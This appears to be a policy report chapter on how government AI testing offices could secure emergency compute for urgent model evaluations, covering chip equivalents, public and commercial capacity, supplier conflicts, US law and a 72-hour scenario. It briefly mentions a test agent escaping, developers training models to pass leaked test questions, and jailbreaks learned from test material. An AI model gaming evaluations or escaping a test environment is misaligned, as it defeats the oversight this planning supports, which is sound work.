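Companies own most of the machines that could run a large AI model, and governments own far fewer. An ordinary emergency test would occupy a few hundred chips out of the millions in company data centres, so enough machines exist. Finding an owner willing to interrupt a paying customer would be harder, and finding machines cleared for secret work would be harder still.

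### How companies overtook the public laboratories

In March 2020 the US government owned the fastest computer in the world, so it could lend it to researchers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public computing power grew about 1.8-fold a year, while private computing power grew 2.7-fold.

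Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI count of chip purchases.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to borrow machines would have to deal with their owner and perhaps also with the company already renting them.

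Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes one of the largest AI data centres, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI that had the computing power of about 1.11 million Nvidia H100s in August 2026 and had cost $35.8 billion. An Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, could draw 1,037 megawatts in November, slightly more than Colossus 2's 946. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and are approximate, because the institute often relies on satellite photographs of cooling equipment. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five.

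The largest known public AI machine in May 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* lists it at less than a quarter of the performance of the original Colossus, which then had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s. El Capitan was therefore equivalent to fewer than 50,000 H100s, or less than a twentieth of Colossus 2 in August 2026. Governments would find it hard to catch up, since the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the record would double about five times while a government spent three years planning and building a machine.

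### The Consortium in today's chips

The Consortium had about 50,000 GPUs. More than half were Summit's V100s, a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017, so treating all of them as V100s gives a reasonable estimate. The datasheet from Nvidia (2019) rates a V100 at up to 125 trillion half-precision (16-bit) operations a second. The total is

50,000 × 125 trillion = 6.25 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

or 6,250 petaflops.

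Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion half-precision operations a second for the H100, with an asterisk. According to another datasheet, Nvidia (2024), starred speeds assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and are half as high without it. Sparsity helps only if engineers have prepared a model so that many of its weights are zero. Without it, an H100 manages about 989 trillion operations a second, nearly eight times as many as a V100. The Consortium's GPUs were therefore equal to about 6,300 H100s.

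Colossus 2 has about 176 times as much computing power as all the Consortium's GPUs combined. Between April and June 2026 it grew by the equivalent of 556,000 H100s. That is an average of nearly 8,000 a day, which is more computing power than all the Consortium's GPUs had.

Epoch AI's method would double the difference, because it compares chips at 8-bit precision where possible. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the V100's datasheet lists no 8-bit speed. By that method, the Consortium would count as about 3,200 H100s.

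Researchers could not have used all of the 6,300, because the machines were also running other work. The estimate leaves out machines without GPUs, but this makes little difference. The part of Fugaku that Japan made available would add the equivalent of about 360 H100s.

A testing office could still do a great deal with 6,300 H100s. They would fill almost 790 servers. At the speed assumed in the previous section, those servers could process that section's 20-billion-token test in about an hour and a half and the trillion-token version in three days. A pool this size is tiny by the AI industry's standards, but it could meet most of the needs of an office like CAISI, though not a full search of a company's logs or the training of a new model.

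The hardware has also become much cheaper for its speed. The U.S. Department of Energy put the commercial cost of the Consortium's resources at more than $1 billion when they totaled 483 petaflops. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 for each H100's worth of computing, and at that price 6,300 H100s' worth would cost about $200 million. The $1 billion and $200 million figures may not measure quite the same thing, and a small buyer would probably pay more per chip than SpaceXAI did.

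### Why scientific ratings do not carry over

The Consortium's published total of 603 petaflops was a rating for scientific simulation. Dividing it by the H100's half-precision speed gives about 610 H100s, a tenth of the right number for AI, which also depends on the kind of AI work.

| What the comparison measures | The Consortium | One H100 | H100s needed to match the Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
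| AI arithmetic (16-bit) | 6,250 petaflops | 0.989 petaflops | about 6,300 |
| Scientific arithmetic (64-bit) | 603 petaflops | 0.034 petaflops | about 17,700 |
| Speed of reading the GPUs' memory | 45,000 terabytes a second | 3.35 terabytes a second | about 13,400 |

Much of the difference comes from precision. A simulation repeats its calculations millions of times, and small rounding errors can build up, which is why scientists prefer 64-bit numbers. A neural network can tolerate much rougher ones. Chip designers have therefore concentrated on low-precision arithmetic, which is faster and takes less space on the chip. A V100 is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, and an H100 is 29 times as fast. (The H100 also has special units that double its 64-bit speed for some calculations, which would reduce the 17,700 in the table to about 9,000.)

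A GPU has to hold its part of a model in memory while it works. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Most of Summit's V100s had only 16, giving a node of six GPUs 96 gigabytes, according to *Accelerating Genome- and Phenome-Wide Association Studies using GPUs*, which used the machine. The version of Llama 3.1 405B that fits in one server of eight H100s would have needed five Summit nodes.

When a model is spread over several servers, the GPUs holding its different parts have to exchange results for every token they process. Inside a server, V100s can exchange up to 300 gigabytes a second and H100s up to 900, but the network between servers is usually much slower, so the GPUs may spend much of their time waiting for data. The drug searches of 2020 mostly avoided this problem because each molecule was a separate job.

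V100s read memory faster than their arithmetic speed would suggest. This helps when a model writes text for only a few users, because the GPUs then spend much of their time fetching weights. A test with thousands of simultaneous attempts would depend more on arithmetic. An office could easily misjudge a machine from its datasheet, so it would do better to run its own software on the machine before a crisis.

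### Public machines an AI office could ask for

Governments still have enough suitable machines for many emergency tests. The conditions for using them vary a good deal.

| Public resource | Who decides | How fast | Secret or dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy laboratories | The department and laboratory directors | Yearly competitions, or days at a director's discretion | Possible at some secure sites |
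| National AI Research Resource (US) | The National Science Foundation, with the organisations that supply the machines | By application | Set up for research and teaching |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | UK AISI, for its own share | As fast as UK AISI can rearrange its own work | In "trusted environments", with no stated level of clearance |
| EuroHPC (Europe) | The partnership that runs it | By application | Companies must publish their results |

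The Energy Department is probably the best place for CAISI to start. Its laboratories lent machines within days in 2020, and some of the laboratories do secret work on nuclear weapons. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes INCITE, the programme through which outside researchers compete for time on machines such as Frontier at Oak Ridge. CAISI could not wait for an INCITE competition in a crisis, so it would need a laboratory director to give it time from the director's discretionary share, as Oak Ridge's director did for COVID-19 research.

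The department is also building AI data centres with companies under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up science. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 America First Policy Institute brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, describes one called Solstice, which the department planned with Nvidia and Oracle for 2026. The brief puts Solstice's capacity at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about 16 times that of the Consortium's GPUs.

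Solstice would be large enough for almost any emergency test, but Oracle, one of its partners, is also one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing. That could create a conflict of interest if CAISI used Solstice to investigate an OpenAI model. Salvador and colleagues suggest that future centres could give companies a share of the ownership or revenue. This would save public money but give those companies a financial reason to oppose interruptions for emergency tests.

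The National AI Research Resource is much smaller. Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that it provided about 3.77 exaflops, or roughly 5,000 H100s. At the 989 trillion operations per second per chip used above, it would be about 3,800. They probably had a slower version of the chip in mind. Both figures are below the Consortium's 6,300.

The programme was also busy. GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that it had supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students. Its new operations centre is supposed to spend its first two years setting up procedures and a single website for applicants. CAISI might get a few hundred GPUs through the programme for an open test, but the programme's reviewers and users shouldn't know about a secret one.

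Britain has made the clearest promise of computing power to its AI testing office, UK AISI. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, guarantees the institute a dedicated share of the national AI Research Resource. UK AISI decides how to use that share, so it would not have to submit a proposal to a panel during an emergency. DSIT also promises to use the wider resource quickly in a crisis, including for "public health threats and security scenarios". DSIT's allocation rules do not give the size of the institute's share or say how quickly other users would have to give up capacity.

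DSIT gives the resource's capacity as 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025. That would be about 21,000 H100s at the half-precision speed used above, or 5,300 at the highest speed Nvidia advertises. The lower figure is more likely because DSIT describes the resource as having "thousands" of new chips. DSIT plans to reach 420 AI exaflops by 2030, which would be about 106,000 H100s at Nvidia's highest advertised speed. It also wants to buy cloud computing for sudden increases in demand.

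Until the new machines arrive, UK AISI may find it hard to borrow computing time beyond its own share. DSIT admitted in July 2025 that researchers routinely asked for more than the country's public systems could provide, and that most of these systems would reach the end of their service lives within 18 months.

EuroHPC, the partnership that runs Europe's largest public supercomputers, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for free time on machines such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Nagar and Eaves don't mention any time set aside for emergencies. PRACE's fast track in 2020 suggests that Europe could add an emergency application route within days, but only for work the usual reviewers could read.

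Companies that use EuroHPC have to publish their results, so the EU AI Office would probably need an exception to run a confidential test of an unreleased model there. The European Union planned nine new supercomputers for AI, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity, but Nagar and Eaves still describe Europe as short of AI computing. Britain is also a member of EuroHPC, so UK AISI could be competing with the EU AI Office for the same machines.

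### The shortage of machines for secret work

The US government has very few AI chips on its classified networks. For example, Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, acquired 28 H100s in 2025, according to Salvador and colleagues. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing of this kind on a classified network. At the speed assumed earlier, 28 H100s would need 13 days for the 20-billion-token test and almost two years for the trillion-token one.

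The brief argues for more spending, so its example may be extreme. A single official also might not know about every secret machine, and the intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories probably have more, as the OpenAI model at Los Alamos suggests. But federal agencies have said that a lack of secure computing is a major obstacle to using AI with sensitive data, and they would compete with CAISI for the same machines.

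Salvador and colleagues want the government to build or convert data centres with at least 100,000 H100s, secure enough for top-secret work. They suggest a timetable of perhaps 18 months, so an office that expected to need such machines would have to arrange access well before a crisis.

The government could also reduce the amount of work that needs classified machines. Much of a hacking test uses ordinary tasks, which could run on a commercial cloud. A few hundred secret questions about weapons would stay on a classified machine. If those questions took 1% of a 20-billion-token test, the 28 H100s could process them in about three hours. The government would still need permission to put the model on its own machine, which could be the hardest part if the model is closed.

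Newer chips offer some protection on machines that the government does not control. Nvidia's H100 has a feature called confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data while they are in use. Nvidia says the H100 was the first chip of its kind to have this feature. It could make it harder for a cloud company's staff to read a test as it ran, which would be useful if the test concerned that company's own model. But security officials would still have to approve the site for classified material, and the company could still see when the government was using its machines and how many.

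### Do commercial clouds have room?

Large AI data centres have some unused capacity. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, and says that average electricity use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At least 3 gigawatts would therefore be unused, more than three times the power of Colossus 2.

Much of the unused capacity is probably not for rent. Some chips are under repair, some are idle for a few minutes between jobs, and others are kept ready for customers who have paid for them. A busy chip also does not always draw its maximum power, so an office could not assume that a company with 30% of its power unused had 30% of its GPUs available.

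Computing also appears to be scarce. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) discussed whether a "compute crunch" was coming, even though two Epoch researchers estimated that supply was growing three- to fourfold. A cloud company that expects a shortage will try to rent out everything it has.

This is less worrying because most tests are small. Finishing a 20-billion-token test in a day would take about 370 H100s, or one three-thousandth of Colossus 2's capacity in H100 equivalents. A large cloud company could very likely find that many without interrupting anyone's work. The trillion-token test would need about 2,600 for a week, preferably in one place if the model was too big for a single server, and other work might have to stop to free them. For an open-weight model, the office might not need to reserve GPUs at all, because the big clouds already run such models and sell access by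 the token.

### Whose work would stop

Organizations other than the best-known AI developers could also supply machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's main AI laboratory and SpaceXAI that add up to about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Customers around the world had received roughly 15 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the five developers were using about 40%, though the estimates are too rough for an exact share. Their share may grow, because Epoch AI reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding computing faster than the world as a whole.

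Google and Meta use many chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos. If they gave up 2,600 H100s for a week, they might lose some money, but nobody would be in danger. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers, some of whom may run hospital or emergency systems, so a company would need to know what each customer was doing before it interrupted any of them.

Among AI developers, research and training would be the easiest work to pause. A training run can usually restart from its last saved state, as many supercomputer jobs can, while chatbot users notice at once if the service stops. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025 and about half to serve users. If the same split applied to its 1.74 million H100s at the end of the year, the trillion-token test would have needed about 0.3% of the half used for research and training. The company might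 still object, since a large training run can depend on thousands of linked chips, and removing a few could stop the whole run.

A developer cannot always hand over the chips that run its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when another company sells products based on those models, the developer may have no operational control over the machines. A request for chips that run OpenAI's models might therefore have to go to Microsoft.

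New data centres could be an easier source of machines. Chips can take weeks or months to go into service after delivery, so their future users may not yet depend on them. At a site growing as fast as Colossus 2 did in the spring of 2026, a government could borrow the next 2,600 H100s and delay the other users by only a few hours on average. In practice, large sites open in stages, so a test could not begin until a stage was ready.

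Colossus 2 also shows that choosing a machine could be awkward. SpaceXAI owns it, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too. If the government borrowed part of it to investigate an Anthropic model, it might take chips that Anthropic was using, and SpaceXAI, an Anthropic competitor, might choose which ones.

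## On what terms could computing be obtained, especially from firms under scrutiny?

A government office that had signed agreements in advance could start an ordinary emergency test within about half a day. Paying for the computing would be safer than accepting it as a gift, because a donor in an AI crisis might want a particular result. It might have built the model under investigation, or might compete with the company that did. Nobody had this worry about IBM or Amazon in 2020, because none of the donors had helped to cause the pandemic.

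Few large suppliers would be neutral. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also makes its own models. If an office tested an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, a bad result could cost Microsoft money. Moving the test to Google's cloud would put it in the hands of a competitor that could gain from a bad result. Using an open-weight model doesn't remove the conflict, because cloud companies sell access to such models alongside their own.

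The Consortium mostly avoided this problem because its members donated computing time to research groups, usually at universities, rather than to a government office that might have to criticise the donors.

### What a supplier could do to a test

A supplier could withdraw. Consortium members had signed only a statement of intent, so they were free to leave, and a company in an AI crisis might have good reasons to withdraw. Its lawyers might fear liability if a test agent escaped, or its paying customers might need the GPUs.

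Delay would be harder to recognise. If a company took two days to approve an account, an outsider could not easily tell obstruction from ordinary caution. Delay can also make a model look safer without anyone altering the results. If slow machines let an office make only 100 attempts before the deadline instead of 300, its chance of seeing a one-in-100 behaviour falls from about 95% to 63%.

The supplier might also see the test material. A developer that learned the questions could train its next model to do well on them without making it safer in general, and a competitor could learn how to jailbreak a rival's product.

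Any influence the company had over the findings would probably be indirect. An office that expected to borrow machines again next month might soften its wording, and engineers lent by the company might steer the office towards a setup that made the model look good. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* lists conflict-of-interest restrictions as one thing that slows the hiring of outside experts. Borrowed engineers might face the same restrictions, so a donation that included staff could take longer to arrange than one of machines alone.

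Excessive caution by a company's lawyers and managers is more likely than sabotage and could waste just as much time. Sabotage seems unlikely because a company caught at it would badly damage itself.

### Ways to depend less on one company

An office could arrange to use several suppliers. Suppose there are three, each able to run the whole test and each with a one-in-five chance of failing to deliver. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This assumes that they fail independently, which would be wrong if GPUs were short everywhere or if companies across the industry disliked the request. With a second supplier, the office could also check for tampering by repeating 5% of its tasks on the other company's machines and comparing the results.

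Using public machines would avoid most commercial conflicts, though some, such as the Energy Department's Solstice, have corporate partners. The office would still have to get priority over scientists already using the machines.

Encryption would help with secrecy, and the confidential computing built into newer chips would let the office check which software was running before it sent its data. But the machine's owner would still control the power and the network, so encryption would not stop the owner from withdrawing or delaying access. An isolated system offers stronger protection if its staff have clearances. Since 2022, the Pentagon has had a contract that lets it buy cloud services, including classified ones, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. CAISI would need the Pentagon's help to use that contract.

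A paid contract would give the office the rights of a customer. It could specify how soon the machines must be ready, how much notice the supplier must give before stopping work, and who may read the logs. It should also permit simulated attacks, which a cloud company's security software may otherwise treat as abuse, and give the supplier no right to review the findings.

The National Science and Technology Council expected its proposed reserve to involve some payment, and suggested exploring ways to reimburse commercial cloud companies. But a paid company would still have an interest in the result, and might rather refund a $200,000 contract than help produce a finding that would cost it far more.

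### Agreements and money under American law

Federal offices need legal authority to accept help as well as to pay for it. According to Cohen and Patel, participants in the reserve's 2024 exercise named several laws that might apply, and one note included a suggestion that the government could "nationalize resources", with computing among the examples. Most realistic options are much milder than nationalization.

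A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do. It is useful for naming contacts and agreeing on priorities, but it usually does not legally oblige either side to supply anything.

A cooperative research and development agreement is stronger. It lets a federal laboratory accept services, equipment and staff from a company, and can keep some of the results confidential for up to five years. NIST has used such agreements for its AI work with outside organisations. However, the government cannot pay the company under one, and the company becomes a partner in the research, which would be uncomfortable if the research were about its own model.

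The Economy Act lets one federal agency pay another for goods or services. CAISI could use it to buy supercomputer time from the Energy Department, if it had the money. CAISI would first have to decide that a company could not do the job as cheaply or conveniently. A need for secrecy might justify that decision, but for ordinary tests a commercial cloud could well be more convenient.

Using the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, would require a presidential declaration. FEMA could then assign work to other agencies and reimburse them. The president can declare an emergency without a state's request if the federal government has the main responsibility, as President Trump did in March 2020. But Congress wrote the law mainly to help states after disasters, so using it for an AI model that had not yet harmed anyone would be unusual. The declaration would also be public and would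 not let FEMA order a cloud company to hand over machines.

The Antideficiency Act is the biggest obstacle to donated computing. It forbids agencies to spend or promise money that Congress has not provided. It also forbids them to accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. A signed waiver could resolve the restriction on voluntary services, because government lawyers treat a service as acceptable if the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment.

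An agency also needs legal authority to accept gifts that add to its budget. The Commerce Department may accept gifts of property, but time on someone else's computer looks more like a service, and the department's lawyers would have to decide whether it qualifies. The emergency exception would be easier to use once hospitals were under attack than during an early assessment of a possible danger.

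The same act bars agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses, though commercial contracts often include such a promise. One agency at the 2024 exercise said that problems with indemnification for intellectual property had already limited its private partnerships. An office would do well to settle these clauses with each supplier before a crisis.

Congress could reduce the need for gifts by making the industry pay. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would have CAISI charge fees to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI could spend the money without yearly approval from Congress. No company could punish CAISI by withdrawing a donation, because all the large developers would have to pay. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs, and CAISI would have to go through a formal rule-making process before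 collecting any.

The draft's section on CAISI gives it no power to accept donated computing. It requires conflict-of-interest rules for private auditors of AI companies but has no similar rules for CAISI's own suppliers. It would also protect information that companies share with CAISI from public disclosure and from use in regulating them. That protection might persuade a company to open its systems quickly, but could make it harder for officials to act on what they learned.

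### Compelling a company to help

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a stronger power to require a company to accept a government contract and complete the work ahead of other customers' orders. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls this "queue-jumping" and explains that an AI company would have to provide its normal product to the government before other customers.

A priority order suits a request for computing well, because the office wants ordinary GPUs sooner than it would otherwise get them, though it would still pay for them. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, runs the system for many of these orders. Under its rules, a company normally has two or three weeks to accept or reject an order, but an emergency order can require an answer within hours.

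The law is less clear about more unusual demands. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that the legality of the threat depended entirely on what the government demanded. By the same reasoning, a demand for 200 GPUs would be easier to defend in law than a demand for a model without its safeguards.

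Hegseth appears to have dropped the threat within days and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, as Lawfare reported. Anthropic promised to challenge any such designation in court. The dispute arose even though the government was a paying customer with a signed contract, so payment alone does not guarantee cooperation. The dispute may also have made AI companies more wary of promising capacity that the government could later demand on new terms.

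The act also requires the president to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution, so a single order for a few hundred GPUs may not need them.

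A bill that passed a House committee 41 to 0 in April would also limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Even a quiet request for machines to check a suspicious model would then require a public declaration first, unless another emergency already covered it.

The law could also lapse soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the temporary law funding federal agencies, signed in September, expires the same day. If Congress let both laws lapse, CAISI might be unable to sign a new contract just as the president lost most of the power to compel one.

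### The airlines' bargain

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet combines legal powers with a commercial bargain. After airlines helped supply West Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948–49, President Truman used the Defense Production Act to create a permanent emergency airlift. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021), the Defense and Commerce departments set up the fleet by joint agreement in December 1951.

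Airlines sign contracts pledging aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. For international flights, each airline must commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four flight crews for each one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The fleet had 450 aircraft from 24 airlines in August 2021. That is less than 7% of the more than 7,000 aircraft in airline service, according to Defense Daily's *Increase In CRAF Planes Would Bolster USAF Airlift For Pacific, Paper Says*.

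In return, the airlines can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. To keep the fleet ready, the U.S. Code's *Level of readiness of Civil Reserve Air Fleet carriers* makes it national policy to give the airlines enough peacetime work to maintain their networks and exercise the system. Airlines also join for patriotic reasons, according to JD Supra's *What Is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

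The military asks for volunteers before it activates the fleet. If too few come forward, it can call up aircraft in three stages, intended for minor crises, a major war and national mobilisation. Airlines then have 24 to 72 hours to provide aircraft and crews. Even then, they still operate the aircraft themselves and keep a "first right of refusal based on operational risk", according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

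The military has activated the fleet only three times, and never at the highest stage:

- **The Gulf War, August 1990 to May 1991.** Airlines flew 5,460 missions carrying 726,000 passengers, at a cost of $1.4 billion, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*. That works out at about $256,000 a mission.
- **The invasion of Iraq in 2003.** The activation ended in June of that year.
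- **The evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021.** Six airlines provided 18 aircraft, which carried people onward from safer bases and did not fly into Kabul.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA hired private aircraft to bring in medical supplies and did not activate the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. A government with a reserve may still find it easier to buy what it needs on the open market.

Much of this would work for computing. The airlines know their duties in advance, the government pays them, and military inspectors check them regularly. A testing office could copy the inspections by running a practice test on each supplier's machines twice a year. It could also arrange for experts in advance. *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends "zero-hour" contracts that let the government call on specialists at once.

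The bargain would be harder to copy for computing. The military is an important customer for many airlines, but CAISI probably spends about $1 million a year on computing, which is trivial to Amazon or Microsoft. A larger buyer would have to negotiate on CAISI's behalf. The government could require any company bidding for its big cloud contracts to supply, say, 200 GPUs within 12 hours at the normal price. Companies would give up very little by agreeing.

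Airlines also have no stake in what the army does after it lands, whereas a cloud company might care a great deal about the result of a test. A reserve can draw only on what its members own. Aviation Week's *USAF* reported that the head of the Air Force's transport command warned in November that a shortage of wide-body airliners could weaken the fleet. A shortage of GPUs could similarly make cloud companies reluctant to pledge any.

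### An assessment in 72 hours

Suppose an unknown group posts the weights of a model at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the model seems very good at hacking and at giving advice on pathogens. Ministers want to know by 6 p.m. on Monday how dangerous it is. The office decides to run the 20-billion-token test described earlier on servers that each process 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. The test would need about 1,111 server-hours.

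Staff take 12 hours to download the model and adapt the tests, and can look for machines at the same time. They need another 12 hours at the end to check the results and write the assessment. If the first run begins *t* hours after the request, they have 60 − *t* hours of computing, and the number of servers they need is

*N* = 1,111 / (60 − *t*).

| Hours until the first run | Hours left for computing | Servers needed | GPUs needed |
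|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 192 |
| 24 | 36 | 31 | 248 |
| 36 | 24 | 47 | 376 |
| 48 | 12 | 93 | 744 |

The office can make up for a day's delay fairly easily by using more machines. After two days, it needs almost four times as many as it would have needed at the start, and after 60 hours no number would be enough. At an illustrative price of $4 per GPU-hour, the computing costs about $36,000 regardless of when it begins.

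**Volunteers on the day.** The office would telephone cloud companies and laboratories on Friday night to ask for help. The Consortium took two to four days to review a proposal, match it to a machine and complete onboarding. The office could skip the scientific review, but its lawyers would have to decide whether it could accept donated computing. A first run on Sunday would be optimistic, and the office would have had no chance to negotiate who could see its tests. This design costs almost nothing between emergencies, but it is the most likely to miss the deadline.

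Under a **standby contract**, the supplier has promised 24 servers within 12 hours. The 72 hours that some airlines have to prepare their aircraft would use up all the time available. Keeping the servers idle all year would cost about $6.7 million (192 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $4 per GPU-hour). If the supplier instead rented them to customers who accept interruptions, and charged a tenth of the full price for the promise, the office would pay about $670,000 a year. The actual fee would depend on how scarce GPUs were, and the supplier might still have an interest in the result.

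With **a permanent reserved share**, the office would already control 24 servers, so it could stop its routine tests and begin the urgent one as soon as its staff were ready. At rental prices this would also cost $6.7 million a year, nearly half of CAISI's 2026 budget, but the office would get useful work from the machines every day. UK AISI has this kind of arrangement on Britain's public machines. At a secure government site, this design would offer the best secrecy and the most independence from AI companies.

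Under **priority rights on public machines**, a national laboratory would move the office's jobs to the front of the queue. Clearing 24 servers on a large machine could take only a few hours if the office had already opened accounts, tested its software and obtained security approval. Otherwise, those steps could take most of the weekend. The yearly cost would be mainly for staff time and practice runs. In an emergency, other researchers would lose about 8,900 GPU-hours, a modest amount for a large laboratory.

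In an emergency cloud purchase, the office would rent servers at the normal price. If it already had an account with a high enough spending limit, it could get them within minutes, provided any were available. Without an account, it would have to find an approved supplier and sign a contract, although federal law lets agencies skip the usual competition when a need is unusually urgent. The office could choose a company with no connection to the model and wouldn't have to explain what it was testing. The main danger is a shortage, because thousands of companies might be renting GPUs that same weekend to test the same model.

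The table assumes that staff need the first 12 hours for preparation in every case. The yearly costs leave out the $36,000 for the test itself.

| Design | Time to first run | Yearly cost | Secrecy | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on the day | 1 to 4 days | Almost nothing | Poor | Weak |
| Standby contract | 12 hours | $0.7 million to $6.7 million | Good if agreed in advance | Moderate |
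| Permanent reserved share | 12 hours | $6.7 million, including routine use | Very good at a secure site | Strong |
| Priority rights on public machines | 12 to 24 hours if prepared | Staff time and practice runs | Good at some laboratories | Strong, unless a company is a partner |
| Emergency cloud purchase | 12 hours with an account, days without | Almost nothing | Enough for ordinary hacking tasks | Moderate |

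Only the questions about pathogens would need a classified machine, so the office could send the hacking tasks to a commercial cloud.

For a test of this size, the best value would probably be accounts with two or three cloud companies, opened and tested in advance, plus priority rights at a national laboratory in case GPUs were short. A small office could afford both and would not have to accept a gift. A standby contract would be worth the extra money if the office had good reason to expect a shortage.

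The trillion-token version of the test, which allows longer attempts, needs 50 times as much computing, or about 1,160 servers with 9,300 GPUs in total if the first run begins after 12 hours. The computing would cost about $1.8 million, which the government could find in an emergency. Keeping that many GPUs idle all year would cost about $325 million, and even a standby fee of a tenth of that would be more than twice CAISI's 2026 budget. The office would probably have to rely on a large public machine or on a priority order under the Defense Production Act, and someone with the authority to sign that order would have to be available on Friday night.
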